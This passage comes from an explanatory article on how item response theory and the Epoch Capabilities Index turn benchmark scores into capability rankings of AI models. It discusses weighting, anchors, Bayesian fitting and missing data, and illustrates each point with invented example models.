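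### Why the ranking follows the total score

At the best fit, the number of tasks a model should solve equals the number it did solve. For a model that solved S tasks out of n,

σ(θ − δ₁) + σ(θ − δ₂) + … + σ(θ − δₙ) = S

In a complete table, all models face the same tasks, so the left side is the same increasing function of θ for every model. A model that solved more tasks therefore always gets a higher capability estimate. Two models that solved the same number get the same estimate, even if they solved different tasks.

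Statisticians call the total score a sufficient statistic, meaning that it holds all the information the table has about a model's capability. Truong and Koyejo prove this from the probability of a model's whole row of results, which is

e^(θS) × e^−(sum of the difficulties of the solved tasks) / [(1 + e^(θ − δ₁)) × … × (1 + e^(θ − δₙ))]

The particular tasks that the model solved affect only the second factor, and that factor doesn't contain θ.

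Under the 1PL model, two AI models with the same total get the same capability estimate, even if one solved a harder task. The one that solved the harder task must also have failed an easier one, and that surprising failure lowers its estimate exactly as much as the surprising success raises it.

As the proof requires, the fitted capabilities in *CWE-bench* follow the order of the raw success rates. *Reliable and Efficient Amortized Model-Based Evaluation* (Truong, Tu and colleagues, 2025) also found that the two measures gave the same ranking on Civil Comments, a dataset of online comments, with a correlation of 0.99.

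The result also holds when tasks are weighted. Each task's part of the log-likelihood is multiplied by its weight, and the best fit then matches weighted totals instead of plain ones. So with a complete table, a 1PL scale ranks the models exactly as a weighted-average index with the same weights on the same tasks would, and all the arguments about how to choose those weights apply to it too.

The fit does change the size of the gaps between models. If all tasks were equally difficult, a model's capability would be the log-odds of its score plus a constant. Going from 50% to 60% would add 0.41, from 90% to 95% would add 0.75, and from 95% to 99% would add 1.65. Real tasks vary in difficulty, so the exact amounts differ, but the scale still stretches gaps near 0% and 100%. Two leading models can therefore have similar average scores but be far apart on the fitted scale, even though the step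 from 95% to 99% on a 100-task test depends on only four tasks.

Tasks that every model solves don't affect the fitted gaps, because each one adds one success to both the actual and expected totals of every model. In a weighted average, such tasks shrink the lead because they still carry weight, as the general knowledge test did for Dogwood and Elm. A nearly saturated task still matters on the 1PL scale, because a rare failure on it lowers a model's total as much as a failure on any other task.

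The fit can also handle gaps in the table, because it compares a model's successes with the number expected on the tasks it took. Suppose one new model takes only tasks C and D from the invented table, another takes only A and B, and each solves one. Both score 50%, but if the difficulties stay as they were, the first gets a capability of 0.87 and the second −0.87. The fitted ranking on an incomplete table can therefore differ from a ranking by average score, and the difference is only as reliable as the estimated difficulties.

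Testers can also use those difficulties to identify the most informative tasks for a given model. A task's information about capability is p(1 − p), where p is the model's chance of success. This is 0.25 when p is 50% but only about 0.05 when p is 95%. The standard error of a capability estimate is roughly one divided by the square root of the total information, so 40 tasks that a model has a 50% chance of passing give a standard error of 0.32, and 400 give 0.10. These figures assume that results are independent once capability and difficulty are known. The true uncertainty is larger if the model fails a whole group of tasks for the same reason, as it may if it handles one tool badly.

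### Tasks with different slopes

The 1PL model assumes that the chance of success rises equally steeply with capability on every task. The two-parameter model (2PL) drops this assumption and gives each task a slope aⱼ as well, which psychometricians call its discrimination:

pᵢⱼ = σ(aⱼ(θᵢ − δⱼ))

*Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026) describes the 1PL model as the special case in which every slope is 1. One additional unit of capability multiplies the odds of success by 7.4 on a task with a slope of 2, but by only 1.6 on a task with a slope of 0.5. When slopes differ, the ratio of two models' odds depends on the task, so specific objectivity no longer holds.

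Under the 2PL model, the total score is also no longer a sufficient statistic for ability, because each success counts in proportion to the task's slope. Suppose three tasks have slopes of 2, 0.5 and 0.5. A model that solves only the first task gets a weighted total of 2, while a model that solves only the other two gets 1. The first model ranks higher under 2PL and the second ranks higher under 1PL, so changing the formula can reverse a lead even when the table of results is complete.

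These slopes are implicit weights, estimated from the data rather than chosen. A task gets a steep slope if strong models nearly always solve it and weak ones nearly always fail, and a shallow slope if success has little to do with how a model does on other tasks. A low weight is welcome if the cause is a wrong answer key. But, as with principal component analysis, a task may also get little weight because it measures a valuable skill that the other tasks miss.

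A three-parameter model also allows for lucky guesses by setting a minimum chance of success. Under the 1PL and 2PL models, the chance of success falls toward zero for very weak AI models. CAISI's data include multiple-choice questions, such as those in the science test GPQA-Diamond, so its 1PL fit is somewhat wrong for those questions. This matters little for frontier AI models, which can answer most of them without guessing.

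Psychometricians have long disagreed about whether to use the richer models. Rasch's followers treat the 1PL model as a requirement for measurement. They hold that a comparison between two test-takers should not depend on which questions they got, and of these models only the 1PL guarantees that. They would drop a question that doesn't fit the model, because they think it also measures something else. Their opponents think that a statistical model should describe the data. They argue that real questions differ in slope, that no data fit any model perfectly, and that dropping misfitting questions loses information. Truong and Koyejo's practical position is to test whether the simple model fits and use it when it fits well enough.

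Ideally, one developer's lead over another would be the same on any set of tasks. But discarding the tasks that don't fit could remove the ones on which developers differ, and the scale would then cover less of what people want from AI models. The richer statistical model, which gives each task its own slope, would have to estimate each slope from at most 35 results, one per AI model, so many slopes would be little better than guesses.

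One way to check how well the 1PL model fits is a test by the statistician Erling Andersen. It splits the test-takers into high and low scorers, estimates the task difficulties separately for each group and checks whether the two sets agree. Comparing American and Chinese models in the same way would show whether some tasks are unusually hard for one country's models. CAISI gives no result of such a check in its May or July report. The benchmark scores suggest that the fit is far from perfect. Under the 1PL model, the more capable of two AI models should be more likely to succeed at every task. In May, however, DeepSeek V4 Pro beat Anthropic's Opus 4.6 on all three mathematics benchmarks but trailed it by 14 points or more on cyber tasks and abstract reasoning.

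### Earlier uses on language models

Much of the earlier work applying IRT to language models was meant to make testing cheaper. In 2024, Felipe Maia Polo and colleagues showed in *tinyBenchmarks* that a model's score on the roughly 14,000 questions in MMLU could be estimated from 100 well-chosen ones, with an error of about two percentage points. Truong, Tu and colleagues later added adaptive testing to the HELM benchmark suite. It picks each new question to suit the model's estimated capability, as some computerised exams do for students.

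In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) fitted IRT models to the results of 192 language models on eight safety benchmarks. For several of the benchmarks, about ten adaptively chosen questions were enough. The paper also describes two 2025 studies. Kipnis and colleagues cut six capability benchmarks from a total of 28,632 questions to less than 3% of that number, and Hofmann and colleagues developed another adaptive method, Fluid Benchmarking. More recently, Ai2's *BenchMIRT* used a version of IRT that estimates several capabilities for each model to examine what each question in a benchmark measures.

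For these uses, a short test only has to reproduce the result of a long one. CAISI needs more from the method because it interprets the distances between models as one country's lead over another.

### How CAISI builds its scale

CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro in May 2026 used 16 benchmarks and 35 models. Its assessment of GLM-5.2 in July used 15 benchmarks and 35 models, with a separate fit for cyber capability. Both fits include older benchmarks, such as Humanity's Last Exam and the cyber test Cybench, as well as the nine for which CAISI reports current scores.

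CAISI says it chose the 1PL model for its simplicity and strong predictive performance, but gives no figures for the latter. Research on similar data makes the claim plausible. *Predicting Task Difficulty Without Rollouts* (2026) fitted the 1PL model to an incomplete table of AI agents and tasks and reported an AUC of 0.937. This means the fitted model gives a randomly chosen success a higher probability of success than a randomly chosen failure about 94% of the time. However, the study calculated this AUC on the same results it used to fit the model, and many of the pairs are easy to tell apart, like a strong agent on an easy task and a weak agent on a hard one. A high AUC therefore doesn't show that the model can measure a small gap between two leading developers.

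The May fit gave equal weight to each of five domains (cyber, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics) and to each benchmark within a domain. This keeps benchmarks with many tasks from dominating those with few, but it also makes each task in a short benchmark count for more, as in the Artificial Analysis index. CAISI's July list has three software and three mathematics benchmarks. If the May rule still applied, one of the 30 problems in OTIS-AIME, a mathematics benchmark, would count as much as about 16 of the 489 tasks in SWE-Bench Verified, a set of real software bugs.

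With complete data, CAISI's ranking under these weights would match a ranking by the average of the five domain scores. On the nine benchmarks in the May results, that average is 83 for GPT-5.5, 71 for Opus 4.6 and 63 for DeepSeek V4 Pro, the same order as on the fitted scale. Cyber accounts for 39% of GPT-5.5's 20-point lead over DeepSeek V4 Pro, though CAISI partly estimated DeepSeek's cyber score. Abstract reasoning accounts for 33%, software about 20%, science 6% and mathematics 2%. Without abstract reasoning, which isn't among the domains in the July report, the lead would be 17 points.

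An agent's result depends on its software and budget as well as the underlying model, so CAISI keeps the software and budget the same. It runs most agentic tests with a standard agent from Inspect, an open-source testing framework. It also limits how many tokens, the pieces of text that a language model reads and writes, each attempt can use. The limit is 1 million weighted tokens on PortBench and the cyber benchmark CTF-Archive-Diamond, and 500,000 on SWE-Bench Verified. According to CAISI, output tokens count in full, unique input tokens at 23% and total input tokens at 2%. For example, an agent might write 100,000 tokens and read 400,000 unique ones, with a total input of 10 million because it rereads its history at each step. It would use 392,000 weighted tokens.

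Testing models under equal conditions makes the comparison fairer, but the resulting capability estimates are specific to those conditions. A model that needs long attempts or works best with its developer's own agent may do worse under CAISI's limits than in ordinary use. CAISI notes that its SWE-Bench Verified scores tend to be lower than those of other testers, probably for reasons like these. In July it also switched off the American models' system-level safeguards so that refusals wouldn't hide what the models could do. Their scores therefore reflect close to full capability, which differs slightly from what the public gets.

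CAISI doesn't explain in its reports how it handles partial credit when fitting the 1PL formula. The formula is for tasks that a model either solves or fails, but PortBench gives partial credit for the share of hidden tests that a program passes, and ExploitBench gives it for each stage of a cyberattack that a model reaches. CAISI could enter these results as fractions or use a cut-off to turn them into passes and failures, and the choice could change the gaps.

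In May, CAISI said it planned to release a fuller account of its method soon. The July report repeats the formula and explains how CAISI draws its trend lines, but doesn't restate the weights. The assessment of Kimi K3 by UK AISI and CAISI, last updated on 12 August, refers readers to earlier reports. Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) discuss statistical models for benchmark results, including estimates of task difficulty, in the NIST report AI 800-3, but it came out in February, before CAISI announced this plan. In early December 2026, NIST's list of updates had no entry recognisable as the fuller account. CAISI's two reports give scores only for whole benchmarks, so outsiders can't use them to refit the scale with other weights, or with a 2PL model, and see how much of a lead remains.

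## Estimating capability from benchmark averages: the Epoch Capabilities Index

CAISI can use results on individual tasks because it runs the tests itself. Launch announcements and leaderboards usually give only one percentage per benchmark, so outsiders can't tell which tasks the model solved. Ho and colleagues therefore fitted their scale to whole-benchmark averages, which let them include many more benchmarks, from commonsense quizzes published in 2019 to research-level mathematics. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) uses the same kind of data.

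Epoch AI ran five of the paper's benchmarks itself, with a consistent setup, and collected the other scores from outside sources, whose methods vary. Reusing existing results means the method needs very little computation, and the fit in the paper took a few seconds. The method requires scores between 0 and 1, so Epoch AI leaves out benchmarks that produce Elo ratings, such as WebDev Arena. Epoch AI also publishes the code, so outsiders can refit the scale with other benchmarks, which they can't do with CAISI's scale.

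### One curve for each benchmark

The ECI gives each model a capability C, and each benchmark a difficulty D and a slope α. The expected score of the model on the benchmark is

expected score = σ(α(C − D)) = 1 / (1 + e^−α(C − D))

This is the curve of the two-parameter model, with a benchmark in place of a task and an average score in place of a chance of success. Ho and colleagues reached it from the simpler assumption that a score rises roughly in a straight line with capability, except where the benchmark is far too hard or far too easy. They then smoothed the corners of that line into a curve.

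A model can get very different scores on two benchmarks because they differ in difficulty. Epoch AI's *Interpreting ECI* lists GPT-5 mini, at medium reasoning effort, with an ECI of 142. The model scored 78% on the OTIS Mock AIME and 19% on FrontierMath. Since the same capability value has to account for both scores, the fit has to place the difficulty of the OTIS Mock AIME below 142 and the difficulty of FrontierMath above it.

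A benchmark's slope depends largely on how much its tasks differ in difficulty. Suppose every task follows CAISI's one-parameter curve. If all the tasks have a difficulty of 0, a model that improves from a capability of −1 to 1 raises its score from 27% to 73%. If half have a difficulty of −3 and the other half 3, the same improvement raises the score only from 45% to 55%. The mixed benchmark has a shallower slope, but it stays informative over a wider range of capabilities.

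Epoch AI illustrates slope with WeirdML and ARC-AGI, two benchmarks that have the same difficulty, 145.4. WeirdML tests how well models write machine-learning code for unusual problems, and ARC-AGI is a set of visual pattern puzzles.

| | WeirdML (slope 0.08) | ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) |
|---|---|---|
| Expected score at ECI 140 | 39% | 25% |
| Expected score at ECI 145 | 49% | 48% |
| Expected score at ECI 150 | 59% | 72% |
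| ECI points needed to go from 20% to 80% | about 35 | about 13 |

When a model's ECI is close to a benchmark's difficulty, one extra ECI point adds α/4 to its expected score, which is 2 percentage points on WeirdML and about 5 on ARC-AGI. Around the middle of the curve, a 10-percentage-point gap between two models therefore suggests a lead of 5 ECI points if the benchmark is WeirdML and 1.9 if it is ARC-AGI. An equally weighted average of benchmark scores would treat the two gaps as the same size.

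A single score can also be turned into a capability reading, by solving the formula for C:

C = D + ln(score / (1 − score)) / α

A score of 72% on ARC-AGI implies an ECI of about 150, while the same score on WeirdML implies about 157. Real models have many scores that imply different values in this way, and a model's ECI is a compromise between them.

### Anchors

As on CAISI's scale, the zero point is arbitrary, because adding the same number to every capability and difficulty doesn't change the predictions. Here the unit is arbitrary too, because doubling every capability and difficulty while halving every slope also leaves the predictions unchanged. The model would therefore fit the data equally well whether two AI models were 1 unit apart or 1,000.

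Somebody has to fix two values to settle this. In the paper, Ho and colleagues used an old commonsense benchmark, WinoGrande, and set its difficulty to 0 and its slope to 1. Claude 3.5 Sonnet then got a capability of 1.81 and GPT-5 got 2.65. For the public index, Epoch AI uses those two models as anchors, at 130 and 150. Any fit can be converted with

ECI = 130 + 20 × (C − C of Claude 3.5 Sonnet) / (C of GPT-5 − C of Claude 3.5 Sonnet)

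Epoch AI chose the anchor values 130 and 150 only to put scores in a convenient range. One ECI point is a twentieth of the gap between the two anchor models, which came out about 14 months apart. In the discussion of the launch post, *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, Epoch staff said they roughly planned to keep these anchors as they added benchmarks, but the index's FAQ says they may revisit them.

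The formula lets readers check how well the paper's estimates have held up. After conversion, the scores for all fifteen notable models the paper lists besides the two anchors are within 2.4 points of those Epoch AI published in September 2026, and ten are within one point. The two sets of estimates share much of their data, so this shows stability more than accuracy. The gaps between models can still change. OpenAI's o3 led Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 by 6.0 points in the paper and by 4.0 points in September 2026. Test settings may explain part of that change, since the paper's entry is for Opus 4 with reasoning limited to 16,000 tokens.

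Epoch AI refits the whole scale when new results come in, so a model's score can move even if nobody has retested it. The two anchor models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5, keep fixed scores, so if new results made the raw gap between them 10% larger, every other lead on the scale would shrink by 9%, even though the leading models had not changed.

### The 2025 method

Ho and colleagues fitted the curve by least squares. They started with every capability and difficulty at 0 and every slope at 1, then adjusted these values to minimize the sum of the squared differences between the predicted and actual scores. With 179 models and 38 benchmarks, the fit has 253 unknowns after anchoring and 1,324 scores to estimate them from, or about five scores per unknown.

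They also added a small penalty for large values, called regularisation, which keeps the estimates finite much as priors do in the one-parameter model. They think their method still probably overestimates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks. Few models do well on those, so most of the scores lie on the flat bottom of the curve and give little information about where its middle is.

Least squares has two weaknesses here. It penalizes a miss of 5 percentage points equally everywhere, although scoring 93% when the predicted score is 98% is more surprising than scoring 45% when the predicted score is 50%. It also weights benchmarks equally, whether their scores follow the curve closely or scatter widely around it.

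The method also produces a single best value for each model, with no measure of uncertainty. The error bars in the paper show how far a model's estimated capability could move before the fit became 5% worse, so they don't correspond to any particular probability. For the public index, Epoch AI later used the bootstrap, refitting the scale to 500 resampled versions of the data and reporting the range from the 5th to the 95th percentile.

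### The Bayesian version

In November 2026, Epoch AI switched the ECI to a Bayesian model. In *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*, Álvarez and Barry (2026) say that its uncertainty estimates are better justified and that it allows direct comparisons between models. The update kept the curve and the anchors but changed nearly everything else.

A Bayesian fit starts from prior assumptions about every model's capability and every benchmark's difficulty, slope and noise level, then uses the data to work out how plausible each combination of values is. The computer draws thousands of these combinations, with more plausible ones drawn more often. A model's ECI is its average capability across the draws, and its 90% credible interval runs from the 5th to the 95th percentile of those draws.

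For the scatter of real scores around the curve, Epoch AI uses a beta distribution, which produces only values between 0 and 1. If μ is the expected score, the standard deviation of the real score is

2σ√(μ(1 − μ))

Here σ is the benchmark's noise level, not the logistic function in the first formula. With σ = 0.1, the standard deviation is 10 percentage points when the expected score is 50%, 6 points at 90% and 2 points at 99%. A score 5 points from the expected value is therefore ordinary in the middle of the curve but a strong signal near the top.

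Each benchmark now has its own noise level, σ, which is estimated along with the other parameters. A benchmark's σ is high if it has few tasks, if outside testers ran the models in different ways, or if it measures a skill that doesn't rise and fall with the others. The fit can't distinguish these causes.

The priors replace the old penalty. The priors for capability and difficulty are flat over a very wide range, so the fit doesn't pull exceptional models toward the middle. For slopes and noise levels, the fit estimates a typical value from all the benchmarks. A benchmark's own estimates stay close to these typical values if it has few scores, but can differ more if it has many.

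Each draw includes a score for every model, so two models can be compared draw by draw. Suppose an invented model, Rowan, gets 158, 160, 162 and 164 in four draws, and another, Sorrel, gets 156, 158.5, 160 and 161.5. Their ranges overlap, but Rowan is ahead in every draw, by between 1.5 and 2.5 points. This happens when the two models' errors have a common source. If both took a hard benchmark whose difficulty was underestimated, both deserve a higher score, and the gap between them hardly changes. Overlapping intervals are therefore weak evidence that a lead isn't real, and the share of draws in which one model is ahead is a better guide.

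Using the beta distribution makes the fit sensitive to how perfect scores are entered. The distribution can't produce exactly 0% or 100%, so Epoch AI enters these as 0.1% and 99.9%. The fit depends on the logarithm of a score's distance from 100%, which is −6.9 for 99.9% but would be −9.2 for 99.99%. Tim H (2026) raised this problem in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped*. On a benchmark with ARC-AGI's slope and a noise level of 0.1, moving the upper cut-off from 99.9% to 99.99% would raise the capability that best fits a perfect score by about 2.3 points. A model's other scores would dilute this effect, perhaps to a small fraction of a point, but models with perfect scores tend to be at the top, where leads of a point or less are common.

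### Why the anchor models have no interval

Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 have no credible intervals because Epoch AI rescales every draw separately so that the two models score exactly 130 and 150. The uncertainty about their capabilities shows up instead in the scores of all the other models, whose intervals describe where they are relative to these two anchors.

Suppose bad luck on a few benchmarks lowers GPT-5's estimate by one point, putting it 19 points above Claude 3.5 Sonnet instead of 20. Rescaling stretches those 19 points back to 20 and all other gaps in proportion. A model that should score 160 gets 161.6, and one that should score 170 gets 172.1. Their order stays the same, but the gap between them grows from 10 points to 10.5.

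Errors of this kind grow with distance from the anchors. In the September 2026 table, which used the older method but the same anchors, the 90% interval is 2.3 points wide for GPT-5.1, 3.4 for GPT-5.2 and 6.4 for Claude Fable 5. Newer models also have wider intervals because fewer benchmarks are hard enough for them. The frontier has since moved further from the anchors. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report a record score of 174 for Claude Fable 5.2, which is further above GPT-5 than GPT-5 is above Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

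### Implicit weights

Nobody assigns weights to the benchmarks in the ECI, but some have far more influence on a model's score than others. How much pull a benchmark has follows from the curve and the noise:

1. Near an expected score of μ, one extra ECI point raises the expected score by αμ(1 − μ).
2. The real score scatters around the expected score with a standard deviation of 2σ√(μ(1 − μ)).
3. Dividing the scatter by the steepness gives the error of the benchmark's capability reading in ECI points, which is 2σ / (α√(μ(1 − μ))).
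4. The most precise way to average several independent readings is to weight each by one over its squared error, which is α²μ(1 − μ) / (4σ²).

The 4 is the same for every benchmark, so a benchmark's relative pull is roughly

α²μ(1 − μ) / σ²

The formula treats difficulties, slopes and noise levels as known and works best for scores that aren't close to 0% or 100%. Doubling a benchmark's slope quadruples its influence on a model's capability score, and doubling its noise level cuts that influence to a quarter. The factor μ(1 − μ), where μ is the model's expected score on the benchmark, is largest at 50%. The capability score therefore depends mostly on benchmarks with steep slopes, low noise and middling difficulty for that model.

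The model that scored 72% on both ARC-AGI and WeirdML has readings of 150 and 157. If these were its only scores and the two benchmarks had equal noise, its estimate would be about 151, because ARC-AGI would have more than five times the weight of WeirdML. This weighting does not reflect a judgment that visual puzzles matter more than machine-learning code.

The weights also change along the scale. With equal noise, the slopes and difficulties of the two benchmarks imply the following:

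| Capability of the model | Expected ARC-AGI score | Expected WeirdML score | Pull of ARC-AGI divided by pull of WeirdML |
|---|---|---|---|
| 145.4 | 50% | 50% | 6.9 |
| 155 | 88% | 68% | 3.3 |
| 163 | 98% | 80% | 1.0 |
| 174 | 99.8% | 91% | 0.2 |

A steep benchmark has the most influence on ECI scores for a while, then loses it to shallower or harder ones. A gap between two 2025 models can therefore reflect different skills from a gap between two 2026 models, even though both are measured in ECI points. This change is gradual and no list of weights records it, whereas in a weighted-average index it happens openly when the publisher releases a new version.

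*A benchmark is a sensor*, a post on the forum LessWrong, expresses the same idea as error bars. Its calculation uses Epoch AI's code and assumes that a benchmark's noise is the same everywhere on the curve. A score of 50% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath then implies an ECI of 161.6 ± 0.75, while a score of 95% implies 176 ± 4. The post notes that this assumption fits badly at the ends of the curve, where real scores vary less. With Epoch AI's current noise formula, the error at 95% would be about 1.7 points.

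The change of method gave nearly saturated benchmarks more influence. Under least squares, a benchmark on which a model should score 95% had about 4% of the influence it would have at 50%. Under the new model, it has about 19%. This makes some sense, since the difference between 95% and 98% on a test without errors is informative. But on a benchmark with wrong answer keys, a difference that close to the ceiling may reflect the errors in the test.

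Epoch AI says that the index gives more weight to the benchmarks that "carry the most signal". As with the slopes of single tasks, this weighting favours benchmarks that agree with the others. If one developer's models are unusually good at some type of task, their scores on it lie far from the curve, which raises the benchmark's noise level and reduces its weight. Epoch AI acknowledges that a highly specialised model may get a low ECI despite being very capable in its own field. The same mechanism can shrink a developer's lead if its strength lies in a field with few benchmarks. This is defensible for an index of general capability, since a skill that doesn't correlate with others is hardly general, but it makes the index less helpful to a customer who needs that skill.

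### Splitting a benchmark in two

Ho and colleagues raise an objection to their own method. If someone splits a benchmark into two halves of similar difficulty and enters them as separate benchmarks, the fit contains two scores instead of one, and the benchmark has about twice as much influence even though no model's answers have changed.

Splitting one benchmark into several can reverse a lead. Suppose Rowan is 6 ECI points ahead of Sorrel according to a coding benchmark and 4 points behind according to a maths benchmark. If the two benchmarks have equal weight, Rowan leads by 1 point overall. If the publisher of the maths benchmark then reports algebra and geometry separately, with Sorrel 4 points ahead on each, and all three scores have equal weight, Sorrel leads by about 0.7 points.

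The Bayesian version solves part of this problem. A model that solves half of its tasks has a standard error of 5 percentage points on a test of 100 tasks and 7 on a test of 50. If a benchmark's noise comes entirely from having few tasks, splitting the benchmark in two makes each half noisier than the whole, so each gets half the weight and the total stays the same. But much of the noise probably has causes that the halves share, such as a developer's heavy training on that type of problem. Each half is then as noisy as the whole, and the total weight doubles. The credible intervals also become too narrow, because the fit counts the same evidence twice.

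The boundaries between existing benchmarks are often as arbitrary as a deliberate split would be, though few people would split a benchmark to influence the ECI. The paper's list includes several old tests of commonsense and school science, and three of the five benchmarks that Epoch AI ran itself are in mathematics. Ho and colleagues say their collection probably leans toward mathematics and reasoning. The old commonsense tests hardly affect leads today, because frontier models score near the top on all of them. Near-duplicates matter more among the hard benchmarks, because each of those still strongly affects leads.

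Fitting to task-level data, with each question entered separately, would remove the simplest form of the problem, because it would make no difference which benchmark a question belonged to. Benchmarks with many questions would dominate the fit, though, so it would need explicit weights like CAISI's. Ho and colleagues consider task-level data a promising direction, but few benchmarks have published it so far.

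Explicit weights can also be used with averages. If a benchmark were split in two and the fit multiplied each half's contribution by one half, the split would not change the result. A publisher could give each field a fixed weight, so that adding a fourth maths benchmark would reduce only the influence of the other three. Ho and colleagues note that users can already give more weight to the benchmarks they trust or care about. Choosing weights brings back the value judgements of the weighted-average index, but the implicit weights also depend on judgements about which benchmarks to collect.

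Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* gives some idea of how much the selection of benchmarks matters. Epoch AI keeps the difficulties and slopes from the general fit and re-estimates each model's capability using only the benchmarks in one field, such as mathematics or software engineering. In its example, a model has a general ECI of 155 and a maths ECI of 160. The model does as well on maths benchmarks as a typical model with a general ECI of 160, but worse on the others. Changing which benchmarks count therefore moves its score by 5 points, or about four months of progress at the frontier's recent pace of 14 points a year.

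### Robustness tests

Ho and colleagues tested how much their results depend on such choices. First, they dropped a random part of the benchmarks 100 times, each time refitting the scale and measuring how fast the frontier was advancing. The median pace was 0.54 units a year, almost the same as the 0.55 with all the benchmarks, and 95% of the results were between 0.43 and 0.64.

The estimated pace of progress is therefore fairly robust, to within about 20%. One model's lead over another is probably less robust, because the pace averages over many models and several years, while a lead depends on perhaps a dozen scores for each model. Dropping a benchmark on which the two differ a lot can change the lead considerably. Selecting benchmarks at random also understates how much the results depend on the choice of benchmarks, because it tends to preserve the collection's mix of fields, so it can't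 show what would happen if the collection leaned toward coding instead of mathematics.

The choice of years affected the estimated pace of progress more than most random selections of benchmarks did. The main analysis starts in 2023. When Ho and colleagues added about 100 earlier results, the estimate fell to 0.42 units a year. Data from before 2023 are sparse, which makes this estimate less reliable in some ways, but progress may in fact have been slower then.

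They also tried replacing WinoGrande with other anchor benchmarks, and using two models as anchors. In principle, a new anchor only relabels the scale, like switching from Celsius to Fahrenheit. In practice, the relative positions moved, but usually very little. The likely cause is the penalty on large values, since which values are large depends on where the zero is.

Finally, they replaced the S-shaped curve with a clipped line, which rises at a constant rate from 0% to 100% and is flat on either side. The two shapes fitted about equally well. The clipped line explained 86.8% of the variation in scores and the S-curve 86.4%, and the typical error was about 10 percentage points for both.

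The two shapes give different estimates of how far one developer leads another, however. Going from 85% to 95% on a benchmark takes three times as much capability as going from 50% to 60% on the S-curve, but the same amount on the clipped line. If that benchmark were the only evidence, two developers whose models score 85% and 95% could thus be three times as far apart on the S-curve as on the clipped line. In a full fit, harder benchmarks limit the disagreement, because the same two models may score 30% and 45% on one of them, where the shapes nearly agree. The difference between the shapes matters most for the best models when few benchmarks are still hard for them.

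## Missing scores and how benchmarks are linked

A fitted scale can work even when most of the score table is empty. In the 2025 data behind the ECI, Ho and colleagues had scores for only 19% of the cells, or about 7 of the 38 benchmarks for the average model. If those scores were scattered at random, two models would share 1.4 benchmarks on average, and nearly a quarter of pairs would share none. In practice, models of the same age share more benchmarks than that, and models from different years share fewer. These counts exclude models with three or fewer scores, so the full collection was even emptier.

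### Six treatments of one empty cell

What a publisher does about a blank can change the size of a lead, and even who leads. Here are three invented models, with scores in percent:

| Model | Coding | Science | Research maths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oak | 90 | 70 | 30 |
| Pine | 93 | 78 | — |
| Spruce | 82 | 54 | 18 |

Pine beats Oak on both tests that they share. Its lead on an equally weighted average depends on how the publisher treats the research maths score:

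| Treatment | Score used for the blank | Pine's average | Oak's average | Pine's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average the available scores | — | 85.5 | 63.3 | 22.2 |
| Count the blank as zero | 0 | 57.0 | 63.3 | −6.3 |
| Drop research maths | — | 85.5 | 80.0 | 5.5 |
| Fill in the other models' average | 24 | 65.0 | 63.3 | 1.7 |
| Fit a latent model | 39 | 70.0 | 63.3 | 6.7 |
| Run the test | 33 | 68.0 | 63.3 | 4.7 |

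The latent model's 39% comes from the other columns. Pine's odds of success are about 1.5 times Oak's in both coding and science, so if all three tests have the same slope, they should also be about 1.5 times Oak's in research maths. A real fit would report Pine's lead in units of capability and leave the cell empty, so the 39% is only that result expressed as a percentage. It is also a prediction, and only running the test would show that Pine is a little weaker at maths in this example than its other scores suggest.

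CAISI's results for DeepSeek V4 Pro include no abstract reasoning score for OpenAI's small GPT-5.4 mini. If each model's available domain scores are averaged, GPT-5.4 mini is 2 points ahead of DeepSeek. If abstract reasoning is dropped for both models, DeepSeek is 2 points ahead, and if the missing score is counted as zero, it is 11 points ahead. CAISI's fitted scale also puts DeepSeek ahead, by 800 to 749. The 95% intervals are ±28 for DeepSeek and ±46 for GPT-5.4 mini, so the order isn't certain.

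### Comparing models that never took the same test

To see how a latent model links two AI models with no test in common, suppose that Aspen, Beech and Chestnut took two tests, each with a slope of 0.1 on the ECI scale:

| Model | Test X | Test Y |
|---|---|---|
| Aspen | 50 | — |
| Beech | 60 | 40 |
| Chestnut | — | 50 |

Aspen and Chestnut both scored 50%, but on different tests. The comparison between them goes through Beech:

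1. Aspen's 50% means that its capability equals the difficulty of test X.
2. Beech's 60% puts it ln(0.6/0.4)/0.1, or about 4 points, above the difficulty of X. Beech is therefore 4 points ahead of Aspen.
3. Beech's 40% on test Y puts it 4 points below the difficulty of Y.
4. Chestnut's 50% puts it level with Y, so it is 4 points ahead of Beech and 8 points ahead of Aspen.

Error grows with the number of tests linking two models. At this slope, a chance error of 5 percentage points on a score near 50% changes the capability reading by 2 ECI points. Comparing two models on one test uses two readings, so if the errors are independent, the lead has a standard error of 2 × √2, or 2.8 points. Chestnut's lead over Aspen uses four readings and has a standard error of 4 points, half the size of the lead. A chain of ten tests would use twenty readings and have a standard error of 8.9 points. Biases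 can grow faster than chance errors. If each of the ten tests favours the newer model by 1 point, the biases add 10 points to the measured lead.

An error in Beech's scores also affects the comparison between the other two models. If Beech's developer trained it heavily on problems like those in test X, and this raised its score there by 5 percentage points, Chestnut's lead over Aspen would be about 2 ECI points too large, even though Chestnut's and Aspen's own scores are accurate.

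Real tables contain many routes between two models, and a fit combines them. Extra routes help most where the connection is weakest. If Aspen and Beech shared nine such tests instead of one, but Beech and Chestnut still shared only one, the standard error of Chestnut's lead over Aspen would fall from 4 points to 3, which is about the error of the single-test link between Beech and Chestnut.

The same problem can affect whole groups. Suppose there are two groups of twenty models. The models within each group share many tests, but the two groups have only one test in common. Leads within each group are precise. But if the shared test favours one group by 3 points, every lead between the groups is off by 3 points, and running more models on that test won't fix this.

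If the groups share only one model instead of one test, the fit can't determine whether a point is the same size in both. The unit is arbitrary, so the fit could double one group's distances from the shared model without changing any prediction. If the groups share nothing, a fit with a penalty or a prior would still produce a lead, but the penalty or prior would determine its size.

The five benchmarks that Epoch AI ran itself reduce this risk in Ho and colleagues' data, because they cover many of the same models and so link the outside results to one another.

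### Anthropic's internal index

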